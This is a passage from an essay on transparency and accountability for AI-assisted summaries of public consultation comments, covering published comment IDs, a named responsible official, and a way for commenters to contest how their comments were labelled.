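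If an agency publishes the comments it receives, outsiders can repeat its analysis. If it also publishes each comment's number next to its themes, they can trace a single claim back to the comments behind it. The agency has to remove personal details first, which is hard when someone describes their job and employer. For sensitive comments, it could publish only the themes and let independent researchers read the full text under a confidentiality agreement.

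Fourie and colleagues also recommend naming a person who is answerable for each decision a model contributed to. For a consultation, this could be the official who approved the theme list and signed the summary. Naming someone is useful only if that person had the time and authority to change the result. Otherwise, the agency has created the kind of scapegoat that Green describes.

The least developed check is the chance to contest a summary. Reboot Democracy lists this among its standards for AI-assisted listening, along with preserving disagreement and connecting what people said to actual decisions. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that offers an early version of this check in face-to-face meetings. It records small-group discussions and can produce an analysis while participants are still in the room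 to correct it. Dembrane says it has supported almost 3,000 projects, but that doesn't show how often participants change the analysis or whether their changes make it more accurate.

A written consultation could use a simpler version. The agency would give each commenter a number for their comment. When the agency published a draft summary, the translator could enter that number, find the comment under "burdens on business" and report that the request for an exemption was missing. An official would correct the label or explain why it was right. If 3% of 10,000 commenters objected and each objection took an official ten minutes, the work would take 50 hours.

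The agency would have to accept objections only about how it had interpreted a comment, or people would use them to argue about the policy again. It would also have to expect organized campaigns to object in bulk. The people who check how their comments were labeled will probably be the confident, well-informed people who are most likely to comment, so staff should also check a random sample of comments from people who did not object.
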